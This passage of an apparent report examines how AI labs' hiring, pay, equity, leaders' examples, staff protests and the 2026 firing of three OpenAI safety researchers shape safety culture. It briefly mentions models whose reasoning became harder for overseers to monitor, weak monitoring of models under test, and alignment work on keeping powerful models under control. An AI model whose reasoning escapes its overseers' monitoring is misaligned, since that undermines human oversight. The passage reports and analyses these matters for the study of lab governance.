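The question is probably a weak filter, because anyone can guess the answer Anthropic wants. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like it. A test like this can reject a candid applicant and accept one who has learned to give the expected answer, much as Kunda's engineers learned to play the enthusiastic employee in meetings.

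Candidates and interviewers may still learn something from the interview question. Every candidate hears that Anthropic might give up its profits for safety, and interviewers hear themselves repeat it. An employee who has asked the question fifty times would quickly notice if her leaders put profits ahead of safety.

Anthropic also gives some recruits a task before they start. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei asks those who chose the company because of a responsible practice to explain this to the companies they turned down. He said in 2024 that after about five such explanations, the rival gets sick of hearing it and sets up a team to do the same thing. The only evidence for this effect on rivals is Amodei's own account. Giving the explanation probably affects the recruits too, since people tend to become more attached to a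 position after defending it in writing.

### Hiring for speed and talent

Other labs advertise different qualities. xAI's job listings have described a small, flat team in which everyone does hands-on work and leadership goes to people who show initiative and consistently deliver. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2025 that he wanted a small, "talent-dense" group for the company's new superintelligence lab. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told Chinese interviewers that he values curiosity and ability more than experience, and that recent graduates fill many of the company's core technical jobs.

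Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who helped build OpenAI's coding product Codex, published an account of the company soon after leaving in 2025. He wrote that it encouraged people to act without waiting for permission and promoted them mainly for having good ideas and carrying them out. He also thought more people worked on safety than outsiders assumed, mostly on practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons.

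These criteria don't exclude people who worry about safety, but an interviewer who tests only for speed and talent won't know whether she is hiring any. The criteria can also make it harder for safety staff to get promoted. At a company that promotes people for getting things done, a tester whose best work of the year was a well-founded request for a delay has less to show than a colleague who launched a product. French-Owen worked on a product, so his account may describe how product staff get promoted better than how safety researchers do.

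### What the job listings offer

Advertised salaries are among the few figures for comparing pay within one company. In Anthropic's 2026 listings, salaries for safety researchers are at the lower end. *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertises a job studying how to keep powerful models under control. *Research Engineer/Research Scientist, Pre-training* (2026) advertises a job on the first stage of building a model. A third listing is for work on reinforcement learning, including teaching models to use computers and write software on their own.

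| Job at Anthropic | Kind of work | Advertised annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment science | Safety | $350,000–500,000 |
| Pre-training | Capabilities | $350,000–850,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | Mostly capabilities | $500,000–850,000 |

The lowest salary for the reinforcement learning job equals the highest for the alignment job. The gap may be recent, because Anthropic earlier offered only $280,000 to $425,000 for what appears to be the same reinforcement learning job.

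These figures leave out equity, which is worth far more than salary to many employees. Each listing also covers several levels of seniority, so the pre-training team may be looking for more experienced people. The alignment and pre-training ranges start at the same salary.

OpenAI's best-known advertisement for a safety job was for a head of preparedness, who would lead the company's work on catastrophic risks. It offered $555,000 plus equity (Fortune, 2025), and Altman warned that the role would be "a stressful job". Senior research scientists at Meta could earn up to $581,000 that year before stock and bonuses (Fortune, 2025). An OpenAI researcher might have noticed that a rival paid some of its scientists a higher salary than her own company offered the person in charge of preparing for disasters, though she would need to know the value of the equity to be sure the scientists were better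 paid overall.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire leading researchers for its superintelligence lab with some of the largest pay packages ever offered to employees. Ruoming Pang, who had run the team that built Apple's AI models, reportedly received more than $200 million. Altman said Meta had offered OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that $100 million was some recruits' total compensation, not a signing bonus.

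The best-known recipients could make models more capable, and people across the industry heard about them. A graduate student choosing between research on training methods and research on testing for deception could see that the first was more likely to make her rich. Meta's existing researchers could also have concluded that the surest way to get a huge raise was to leave and be rehired.

The money doesn't seem to have kept people at Meta. The company hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to the People in AI figures. Dario Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic would not match Meta's offers, because it would be unfair to pay one employee many times more than an equally skilled colleague. By taking this position, he risked losing staff to competitors who were bidding for them. It also fits Anthropic's practice of making standard offers and not negotiating.

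### Shares in the company

Equity gives safety and capabilities staff the same interest in commercial success. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, its 5,300 employees held about $232 billion in stock and options, an average of $44 million each, according to *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026). Early employees held much of this. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million each, which suggests a typical employee held around $10 million.

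That employee would now lose about $100,000 on paper if the share price fell 1%, and about $10 million if the stock went to zero, as in the interview question. A tester who finds a serious flaw just before a launch knows that reporting it could cost her and her colleagues $100,000 or more. She may report it anyway, but her employer has given her a personal reason to hope she is wrong.

Wealth could also make employees more independent. Anthropic let them sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading, worth about $1 million for a typical employee. Someone with that much money can afford to argue with her manager or resign.

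OpenAI relies on equity too. Its British subsidiary paid 110 employees £87 million in 2025 and gave them another £168 million in shares, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a report in The Guardian. Shares therefore made up about two thirds of their pay.

Leaders' rewards are also financial. *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Elon Musk's latest stock awards at SpaceX, which owns xAI, depend on the company's market value and on goals such as a colony on Mars, while the Amodeis' awards depend on their staying at Anthropic. Gerut mentions no safety target for either company. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, though the pledges aren't legally binding.

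### Where safety careers lead

Some people who began in safety have risen very high. Dario Amodei led OpenAI's safety team, became its vice president of research, and then left to found Anthropic. But he also oversaw the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, so an ambitious safety researcher could conclude from his example that she should work on capabilities too.

Jan Leike's career shows how much a safety leader's influence depends on the person above him. At OpenAI, his Superalignment team lost its strongest advocate when Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, stopped coming to work. After Leike moved to Anthropic in May 2024, TechCrunch reported that he would answer to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer. Unlike Sutskever, Kaplan was still in favor with his company's chief executive.

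OpenAI's first two heads of preparedness both left safety work for other jobs at the company. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's latest job opening pays over half a million* reports that Aleksander Madry, the first head, took a new role in July 2024. His new job was in research on AI reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, was running OpenAI's recruitment a year later. OpenAI's listing for the next head, *Head of Preparedness*, placed the job in the Safety Systems department, so whoever got it would probably report to that department's head and not directly to Altman.

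Colleagues saw Madry and Quiñonero Candela, one after the other, leave one of OpenAI's most important safety posts for work outside safety. OpenAI may have moved them because they were good, and managers change jobs often at a company that grows this fast. OpenAI's head of safety then left in the 2026 reorganization.

Evan Hubinger's career is a counterexample. He came to Anthropic from a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, led a team that looks for flaws in the company's own safety methods, and now leads its alignment science. He was among the colleagues who publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's parting warning. *The State of AI* reports that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Other employees could see that someone with these views had risen to a senior job and felt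 free to express them. Still, others who reached senior posts have left, including Mrinank Sharma. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that he was one of several safety researchers who quit Anthropic and OpenAI within about a week in February 2026.

Rohin Shah joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist in 2020 and rose to lead its work on the safety of artificial general intelligence. In 2024 his team was part of a larger safety group led by Anca Dragan, a professor the lab had recruited from Berkeley. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was the group's executive sponsor. A sponsor can argue for a team among senior executives but doesn't necessarily manage its leader or set its budget.

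Formal credit is less of a problem than promotion. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), for instance, lists the people who worked on model safety alongside those who trained the model. Credit among colleagues is harder to earn when good work means that nothing goes wrong. Like Schein's product managers at General Foods, a researcher can be promoted before anyone can judge the results, because a launch can look successful long before any harm from the model appears.

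### Who can stop a launch

Employees can learn more from who makes the final decision than from titles. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, an internal group advises on a model's risks, and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice. A board committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can delay a release. Kolter is unusually independent because he doesn't work for Altman, but employees don't see him at work every day.

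Anthropic's 2025 policy had the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide whether models were safe enough to release. Kaplan had taken on the second role in 2024 while remaining chief science officer, so he also led the research that made the models more powerful. This puts someone responsible for safety at the top of the company, where he is hard to ignore or keep uninformed, but it also asks him to judge the results of his own work. At Google DeepMind, the chief operating officer and the head of responsibility have jointly chaired the council that reviews the lab's projects.

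Anthropic's ownership structure also gives safety researchers some influence. Chris Olah, a co-founder known for studying the inner workings of models, receives the same pay as the chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), he also has one of seven votes in the company through which the founders will cast 50.1% of shareholder votes on most matters. He has this position as a co-founder, so it doesn't show that a safety researcher who joined later could rise as far.

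An independent trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body, and points out that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support. Employees receive a special class of shares that lets them vote on this and a few similar matters. So Anthropic's hiring also affects who could help the founders overrule the trust.

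Researchers whom a rival would pay tens of millions of dollars to hire can influence leaders without a formal vote, because they can threaten to leave and leaders know what it would cost to replace them. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reported that elite researchers were leading a rebellion that was reshaping OpenAI and Anthropic. A safety warning may therefore carry more weight from someone who trains the company's best model than from someone whose job is to raise safety concerns.

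### Scarcity as an explanation

The market may explain much of the pay gap. Training a leading model can cost more than $100 million, so a researcher who makes training slightly more efficient can save a company far more than her salary. 宁 argues that companies set these salaries based on how much they would lose if a rival hired the person, and that the premium will shift to another skill once that skill becomes scarcer. On this view, Meta's offers reflected a shortage of a few hundred people and are weak evidence of what Zuckerberg values.

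Safety failures can be just as expensive, though. OpenAI lost weeks of training after the Hugging Face attack, and an employee who had prevented it would have been worth almost any salary. But nobody could have shown how much money she had saved. Safety researchers may also accept lower pay because they care about the work, or because their other offers come from universities and nonprofits, so lower pay doesn't necessarily mean that a lab values them less.

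Shared skills should narrow the pay gap between alignment and pre-training. Anthropic's alignment listing asks for people who can build and run machine learning experiments, and many of them could do capabilities work instead. If the company paid them much less for alignment work, it would risk losing them to its capabilities teams. The equal starting salaries for alignment and pre-training fit this explanation. The difference at the top of the ranges probably reflects experience with very large training runs, which few people have.

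Pay is therefore weak evidence of what leaders value, even though ambitious employees will respond to it. Promotions are better evidence, because a chief executive doesn't have to outbid anyone to make a safety researcher a vice president or give her the power to stop a launch.

A proper comparison would follow safety and capabilities researchers who joined at the same level and record their pay and promotions for several years. The best-known figures can't be used for this. OpenAI's British accounts combine everyone at the subsidiary, and the People in AI estimates count all research scientists together. The job site that carried Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) calculated a median salary of $300,000 from 89 listings for research engineers, without separating the two kinds of work. Anthropic could make the comparison more easily than most labs because it doesn't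 negotiate pay, which removes one common reason why two people at the same level earn different amounts.

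## What do leaders teach by example, and can staff change their minds?

Employees learn from promotions which work their leaders reward. They learn other things by watching the leaders themselves, such as how openly to admit a mistake and whether the security rules apply to everyone. Schein grouped this kind of example with deliberate teaching and coaching as one mechanism, but he thought employees learned more from what leaders did when they weren't trying to teach.

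When Sam Steinberg, the Canadian supermarket owner, was on vacation, he phoned his office at a set time every day and asked detailed questions about the business. He kept doing this in semi-retirement, from a home thousands of miles away. His managers learned from the calls how closely he expected them to follow their own stores, which a training video could hardly have taught them.

A speech is easy to prepare, and the audience knows that the speaker wants to make a good impression, but keeping up an act every day is much harder. Only people who work near a leader see how the leader behaves day to day, though. At a lab with thousands of employees, most know the chief executive from meetings, chat messages and the news.

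### Talks, chat and long hours

OpenAI runs almost entirely on Slack, a workplace chat program. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI's Slack-driven evolution* reports that Calvin French-Owen, a former Codex engineer, received about ten emails while he worked there. He wrote that executives often joined discussions on Slack. A quick reply from Altman can reach far more people than would overhear him in a corridor, though executives also know that somebody may leak what they write.

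Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in early 2026 that he spent at least a third of his time on Anthropic's culture. Every two weeks he talks to the whole company from a document of three or four pages, then takes questions. This is mostly prepared teaching, which Schein considered the weaker kind. But employees who attend regularly can compare what he says with what he said two months earlier and see how he reacts to a hostile question.

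Google's Sergey Brin taught partly by example. In February 2025 he advised Gemini staff to be in the office at least every weekday and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity. He was following his own advice, having come back from semi-retirement to work on Gemini himself. Employees would have learned that catching up with rivals was urgent, but not how careful to be.

Outsiders know very little about the informal conduct that matters most for safety. An executive who waits three days for a security approval, like everyone else, sets a useful example, but journalists are unlikely to hear about it.

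### Who signed Pacing the Frontier

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several labs published a joint statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. It argues that each company is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the statement does not ask anyone to slow down now. The number of signatories later rose to 1,171.

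The names are public, so employees could see whether their bosses had signed. The "leading signatories" here come from the first twenty names on the list.

| Company | Leading signatories | Chief executive | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Five co-founders, including Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan | Signed | Endorsed the statement |
| OpenAI | Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist; Mark Chen, chief research officer | Altman was not among the twenty, but said that day that AI might have to slow down | Endorsed the statement |
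| Google DeepMind | Anca Dragan, head of AI safety; Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer | Hassabis was not among the twenty, but had called for an international standards body | Did not immediately reply to CNN |
| Meta | Shengjia Zhao, chief scientist; Summer Yue, director of alignment and risk | Zuckerberg was not among the twenty, and in September opposed a coordinated slowdown | Declined to comment |
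| xAI | None | Musk was not among the twenty, but in September backed Amodei's call to slow down together | Not reported |

The companies' responses and Altman's podcast remark come from *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report published by ABC7 San Francisco.

A chief executive who didn't sign may still have agreed. Altman, for instance, could raise the subject with White House officials directly, and said in July that he had. The signatories asked governments to prepare for a slowdown but didn't commit any lab to one, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they would give up.

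It probably affected employees more by showing them which opinions were safe to express. An Anthropic engineer who saw five co-founders on the list needed no courage to add her name, and might have felt awkward leaving it off. The same thing had happened at OpenAI in November 2023, when more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring Altman back. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, later said there had been pressure to sign. A long list of names can look like a staff revolt even when some people signed to please their managers or colleagues.

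### Zuckerberg disagrees with his chief scientist

In a comment beside his signature, Zhao wrote that AI was progressing at a rate society might not be ready for. Seven weeks later, after Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown, Zuckerberg wrote on X that every lab already had the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without asking its rivals to go first. Later that month he told NBC News that the industry had "plenty of commercial incentive to get this right", according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

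Zuckerberg's case depends on role modeling. If Meta really held Muse back for safety, its employees saw their leaders accept a delay without waiting for anyone else, which should teach them more than a signature would. But the public has only his explanation for the delay. His argument about incentives is also hard to reconcile with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to prevent it and its staff still let the test run.

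*扎克伯格加入AI安全论战* (胡含嫣, 2026) reports that Amodei also wanted to set an example, describing slowing down at a September 15 event as a way to show that everyone could do better. A month earlier, however, Anthropic had said it did not need to slow down the way OpenAI had. Amodei's employees had heard him argue for restraint more often than they had seen him practice it, though the extra safeguards on Fable 5 were a real sacrifice.

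Meta's researchers could take the disagreement as a sign that senior people there can speak their minds, since Zhao publicly took a position close to the one Zuckerberg later rejected. But Zuckerberg's position was also the company's, so they may have concluded that the chief scientist's opinion has little effect on company policy. The two men didn't flatly contradict each other, since someone can want governments to have the tools for a slowdown and still think that labs shouldn't coordinate one now.

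### What Altman told staff in September

Altman discussed slowing development with OpenAI's employees at an all-hands meeting in the second week of September. He said the company might change its pace, perhaps together with a few other labs, but that some of them might not agree. This account comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg, as retold in 金融界's *OpenAI将踩下AI“刹车”？* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* adds that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might hinder a joint slowdown.

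These remarks were cautious, and Pachocki, the chief scientist, had already gone further. He had published an essay in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become normal until the labs had common safety standards. Employees heard their chief executive move toward a view that his chief scientist and hundreds of their colleagues had expressed in public.

OpenAI had recently paused some of its training, so the company's actions partly matched Altman's words. But it had also launched a new model, Astra, the week before. Siddiqui reports that demand was so heavy that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan while it added computing capacity. An employee could have listened to Altman talk about slowing down and then returned to urgent work on serving more customers.

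It is hard to say how much employees had influenced Altman. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that Tuesday with a warning that spread widely online, and more than a thousand people had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. But Altman was also facing the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and growing pressure from politicians, and either could have led him to give the same speech.

### The president's $25 million

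A dispute over political donations provides better evidence of staff influence. In 2025, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that campaigns against candidates who want stricter AI regulation. Super PACs are American political groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026.

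In early 2026, after Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that campaigns for more regulation, Chris Lehane, who runs global affairs at OpenAI, wrote to employees that the company would not make similar donations. Gold reports in *Why OpenAI says it isn’t spending on Super PACs* that Lehane wanted the company to keep control of its own political spending. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken a different approach by giving $25 million. He said the donation was personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation.

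In May, employees questioned Lehane about the super PAC at a meeting. On June 1, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed a public statement for them, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026), a Semafor article based on internal Slack messages. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that no outside political group represented the company.

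Employees still warned on Slack that Brockman's support for the group was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to competitors such as Anthropic, according to a summary of the messages in the Emirati newspaper الإمارات اليوم (*خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك".. رئيس "أوبن إيه آي" يرضخ لضغوط*, 2026).

Ten days after the statement, Brockman wrote to staff that he felt "terrible" about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company, and that he had no plans to donate more "at this time". According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), he never announced this publicly, and The New York Times reported it only on September 30.

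Some employees went further in July and pooled more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, note that this put them on the same side as their company's main competitor. The donations also suggest that they weren't afraid to oppose their president openly. But if their complaints did stop Brockman's second donation, they kept about 125 times as much money out of the election as the employees gave to the Guardrails Alliance.

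### Was it really the staff?

The super PAC had expected the second $25 million in the first three months of 2026, but it didn't arrive. Brockman may therefore already have had doubts before the messages in June. In a May interview, he said he disagreed with some of the group's spending.

There was also pressure from outside. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, writes that the public had turned sharply against AI and data centers, which made any link to the group embarrassing. Some of the examples came too late to explain Brockman's decision. About a hundred Democratic campaign workers, for instance, did not urge their party to refuse the group's money until September. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI.

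Brockman's message supports the employees' version, because he complained that the issue had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He had little reason to mention a distraction that didn't exist, though a leader writing to unhappy staff would naturally emphasize their feelings. Staff pressure was probably a major cause and may have turned a delay into a refusal.

The result was limited. Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Brockman apologized for the trouble the group had caused but didn't say he had been wrong to support it. By September, OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). That was much closer to what the protesting employees wanted, but the Hugging Face attack had happened in between, so their protest may not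 have caused the change.

Employees may also have noticed which arguments worked. They warned Brockman about OpenAI's reputation and about losing researchers, and both would have worried him whatever he thought of regulation. Employees with a different complaint, even a moral one, might now present it as a recruitment problem.

### Protests at Google

Google's employees won a bigger concession in 2018. Thousands signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage with AI, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. In February 2025, however, its leaders removed that promise, with Sundar Pichai still chief executive.

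Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a similar letter about military contracts in May 2024. According to TIME, they were still waiting for a meaningful response that August. Failed protests get much less attention than successful ones, so the famous cases make employees seem to get their way more often than they do.

### Does culture still come from the top?

In a conference talk that Human Synergistics quotes, Schein said that the chief executive owns the culture, and that he had often seen good changes in the middle or at the bottom of a company vanish when a new chief executive arrived. Google dropped its promise about weapons even though its leader had not changed.

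Elsewhere Schein allowed for influence in both directions, writing in the preface to the third edition of his book that culture also "defines and creates leaders". Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Leadership What Is Old and What Is New* (2015), an essay in the same spirit, treats leadership as something people can do in any situation, whatever their position. An engineer who is the first to object in a Slack channel would then count as a leader. This broader definition is more realistic but makes the theory less informative, because if anyone who influences colleagues is a leader, "leaders create culture" means little more than "people create culture".

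The 2023 letter is the most dramatic case of employees overruling the people above them. They threatened to follow Altman to a new AI team at Microsoft (Fortune, 2023), and he was back within days. But they were defending their chief executive against a board that most of them rarely saw. This fits Schein's view quite well, since the leader they worked with every day had far more influence over them than the board that could fire him.

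The Brockman episode is harder to explain with a purely top-down theory, because employees opposed a founder who was still in charge. Schein could reply that the employees learned from how Brockman responded, but this wouldn't be evidence for the theory, because he could have said the same if Brockman had ignored them.

Brockman gave up a personal donation, and Google gave up a contract that was tiny by its standards, but none of these protests made a lab hold back a model its leaders wanted to release. Employees can evidently change some of their leaders' decisions, but there is little sign yet that they can change the ones the business depends on.

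Brockman's critics may have held their values before they joined OpenAI, in which case hiring mattered more than anything he did. Or they may have learned them at OpenAI, partly from what he and the other founders used to say, and then held him to it. OpenAI could check by comparing the share of new and long-serving employees who objected. If new employees were as likely to object as those who had been there for five years, the critics probably didn't learn their values at the company.

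## What does the dismissal of internal critics teach those who stay?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI employees openly opposed their president's political donations, and hundreds signed *Pacing the Frontier*, apparently without repercussions. In October the company fired Jasmine Wang, the safety researcher who coined the term "pacing", and two colleagues. OpenAI says the firings had nothing to do with their views on safety.

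Schein grouped dismissal with hiring and promotion as one mechanism. He thought every group has to agree on who belongs and what it punishes, and dismissing a member partly settles both. Most companies have more rules than anyone enforces, so employees learn which ones are taken seriously partly by noticing who gets dismissed.

A dismissal teaches those who stay what to avoid only if they know what the person did. When Ken Olsen threatened to fire managers who exaggerated their orders, he named the offense, and everyone in the room knew how to avoid it. If leaders give no clear reason, employees will look for one themselves because, as Schein observed, groups find it hard to leave an alarming event unexplained.

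Suppose a researcher does ten things that involve outsiders, such as writing joint papers, answering an auditor's questions and messaging a former colleague. Her company fires somebody over one of the ten. If it says which, she can stop doing only that one. If it doesn't, each has a 10% chance of being the one that gets people fired. If she has $1 million in shares to lose and expects the company to find out, doing any of them costs her $100,000 on average. She gains little personally from talking to an auditor, so she might sensibly stop doing all ten, even though her employer wanted her to continue nine. The numbers are invented, and a real employee would have some idea which activities were riskiest, but the company could still lose a lot of useful contact with outsiders.

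Colleagues may also be wrong about why someone was dismissed, and what they believe may not change how they behave. A company can fire someone for a real leak and still frighten employees who think the person was fired for speaking up.

### The October 2026 firings

On September 1, 2026, The Information published an article about the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra. The design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to follow. OpenAI suspected a leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. That month, the security team called in Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Some of the researchers had been writing to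 Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, using disappearing messages.

Korbak and Balesni had professional reasons to talk to outsiders about this subject, which also made them obvious people to suspect. Korbak had studied why the reasoning of models like Astra had become harder to monitor, and he was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni was trying to get several labs to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable.

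OpenAI dismissed all three researchers on October 1. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak said that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Each later described the reason they had heard for the dismissal.

| Researcher | Reason the company gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
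|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; nobody gave him details or put anything in writing | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | She opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it; she opened the message by accident and told the executive within minutes |
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared any, removed sensitive details from documents, and kept his managers informed |

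On October 8, Korbak and colleagues published a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. In it, they deny being The Information's source and say the article damaged their efforts to limit models that nobody can monitor. They also say the firings and the rumors that followed made their former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. One rumor concerned a memo to the board that someone had shared, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. Wang went further on X, warning current employees who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups that "you could be next".

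OpenAI first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In its public reply on October 9, it said it had reached this conclusion after "a thorough investigation" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press reported. A research leader had already told staff in a memo that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns.

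### Could both sides be telling the truth?

An AI lab has to be able to fire people who leak its secrets. A rival could copy a new model design in months, and if the design makes models harder to monitor, a leak could spread the problem the three researchers wanted to prevent. Safety researchers see some of a lab's most sensitive work, so a lab that exempted them from its rules would soon have to stop showing it to them. Theft is also a real risk. The authorities recently arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of bugging a room where executives met. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

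Legal protection can also depend on who receives the report. Since January 2026, California has protected certain safety staff at the largest AI developers who report serious dangers to the authorities or to someone inside the company with the power to act. That protection doesn't obviously cover messages to a researcher at a nonprofit.

The disappearing messages can't prove that their author leaked anything. People who work in security often use them as a routine precaution against hackers. But an investigator would naturally find them suspicious, because nobody can check what they contained.

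The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In their defense, Korbak and colleagues mainly appeal to OpenAI's working norms "as they stood at the time", and say the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the investigation was under way. OpenAI says its policies were clear. A company can have a clear written rule that managers have ignored for years, and employees who learn by watching colleagues will learn to ignore it too. If that happened here, the researchers could have followed normal practice and still broken the rules. Their former colleagues would have good reason to worry, since many had presumably picked up the same habits.

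It is also possible that the researchers did something worse than they describe, or that OpenAI used a minor breach as an excuse. Balesni calls the official reason a pretext. Outsiders can't tell, because OpenAI has not disclosed:

- what information each of them shared or mishandled, and with whom
- which written rules they broke, and when those rules came into force
- whether its investigators ever found The Information's source
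- whether other employees had done the same things and kept their jobs

OpenAI has fair reasons to withhold some of this, since publishing the evidence could reveal the secrets it wants to protect, harm the reputations of three people looking for work, and invite a lawsuit. But it could tell its staff, without discussing anyone in particular, which contacts with outside researchers it allows. The three asked for this in their letter, and OpenAI says it supports the letter's recommendations.

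Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that twenty House Democrats sent Altman eleven sets of questions on October 29, including what the researchers had shared, why that justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised concerns. They wanted answers by November 13, but OpenAI does not appear to have published any.

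Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast for the models to ship on time. An employee who knew about this exchange and the October firings could conclude that raising concerns internally achieved little and that talking to outsiders was dangerous. OpenAI's leaders might not have meant to teach either lesson.

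### Gebru and Mitchell at Google

Google faced a similar dispute six years earlier. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led its Ethical AI team. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied that she would arrange a date to leave unless Google met certain conditions. Google answered that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says that Google fired her. Google also objected to an email in which she had told colleagues that their work on diversity was pointless because nobody held the leaders to account.

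Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and fell short of the company's standards. Companies do review their researchers' papers, and few managers would welcome an ultimatum. But many colleagues doubted that this was a routine dispute over quality, because Gebru's job was to study the harm AI could do and language models were becoming central to Google's business.

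In February 2021, Google fired Mitchell as well. It said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had used software to search her own messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. If so, she may have broken a reasonable security rule while trying to document what she saw as retaliation.

Colleagues' beliefs are unusually well documented. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter that accused the company of censoring research and retaliating against Gebru. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologized to staff because the episode had led some of them to question their place at Google. A few employees resigned, and Samy Bengio, the manager to whom both women had reported, left in April 2021. At first, then, the dismissals led people to protest more openly. But joining thousands of others in a protest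 is fairly safe, and it is weak evidence of whether a researcher working alone later chose a less awkward topic.

### Earlier firings at OpenAI

OpenAI had already fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent some time on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* says the dismissals came after an internal power struggle and describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman the previous November. Silicon UK reported that the company had investigated first, but that it was not clear what information the two had supposedly leaked.

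Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said he had earlier sent the board a memo criticizing OpenAI's security, and that the company told him the memo was part of the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to the dismissal.

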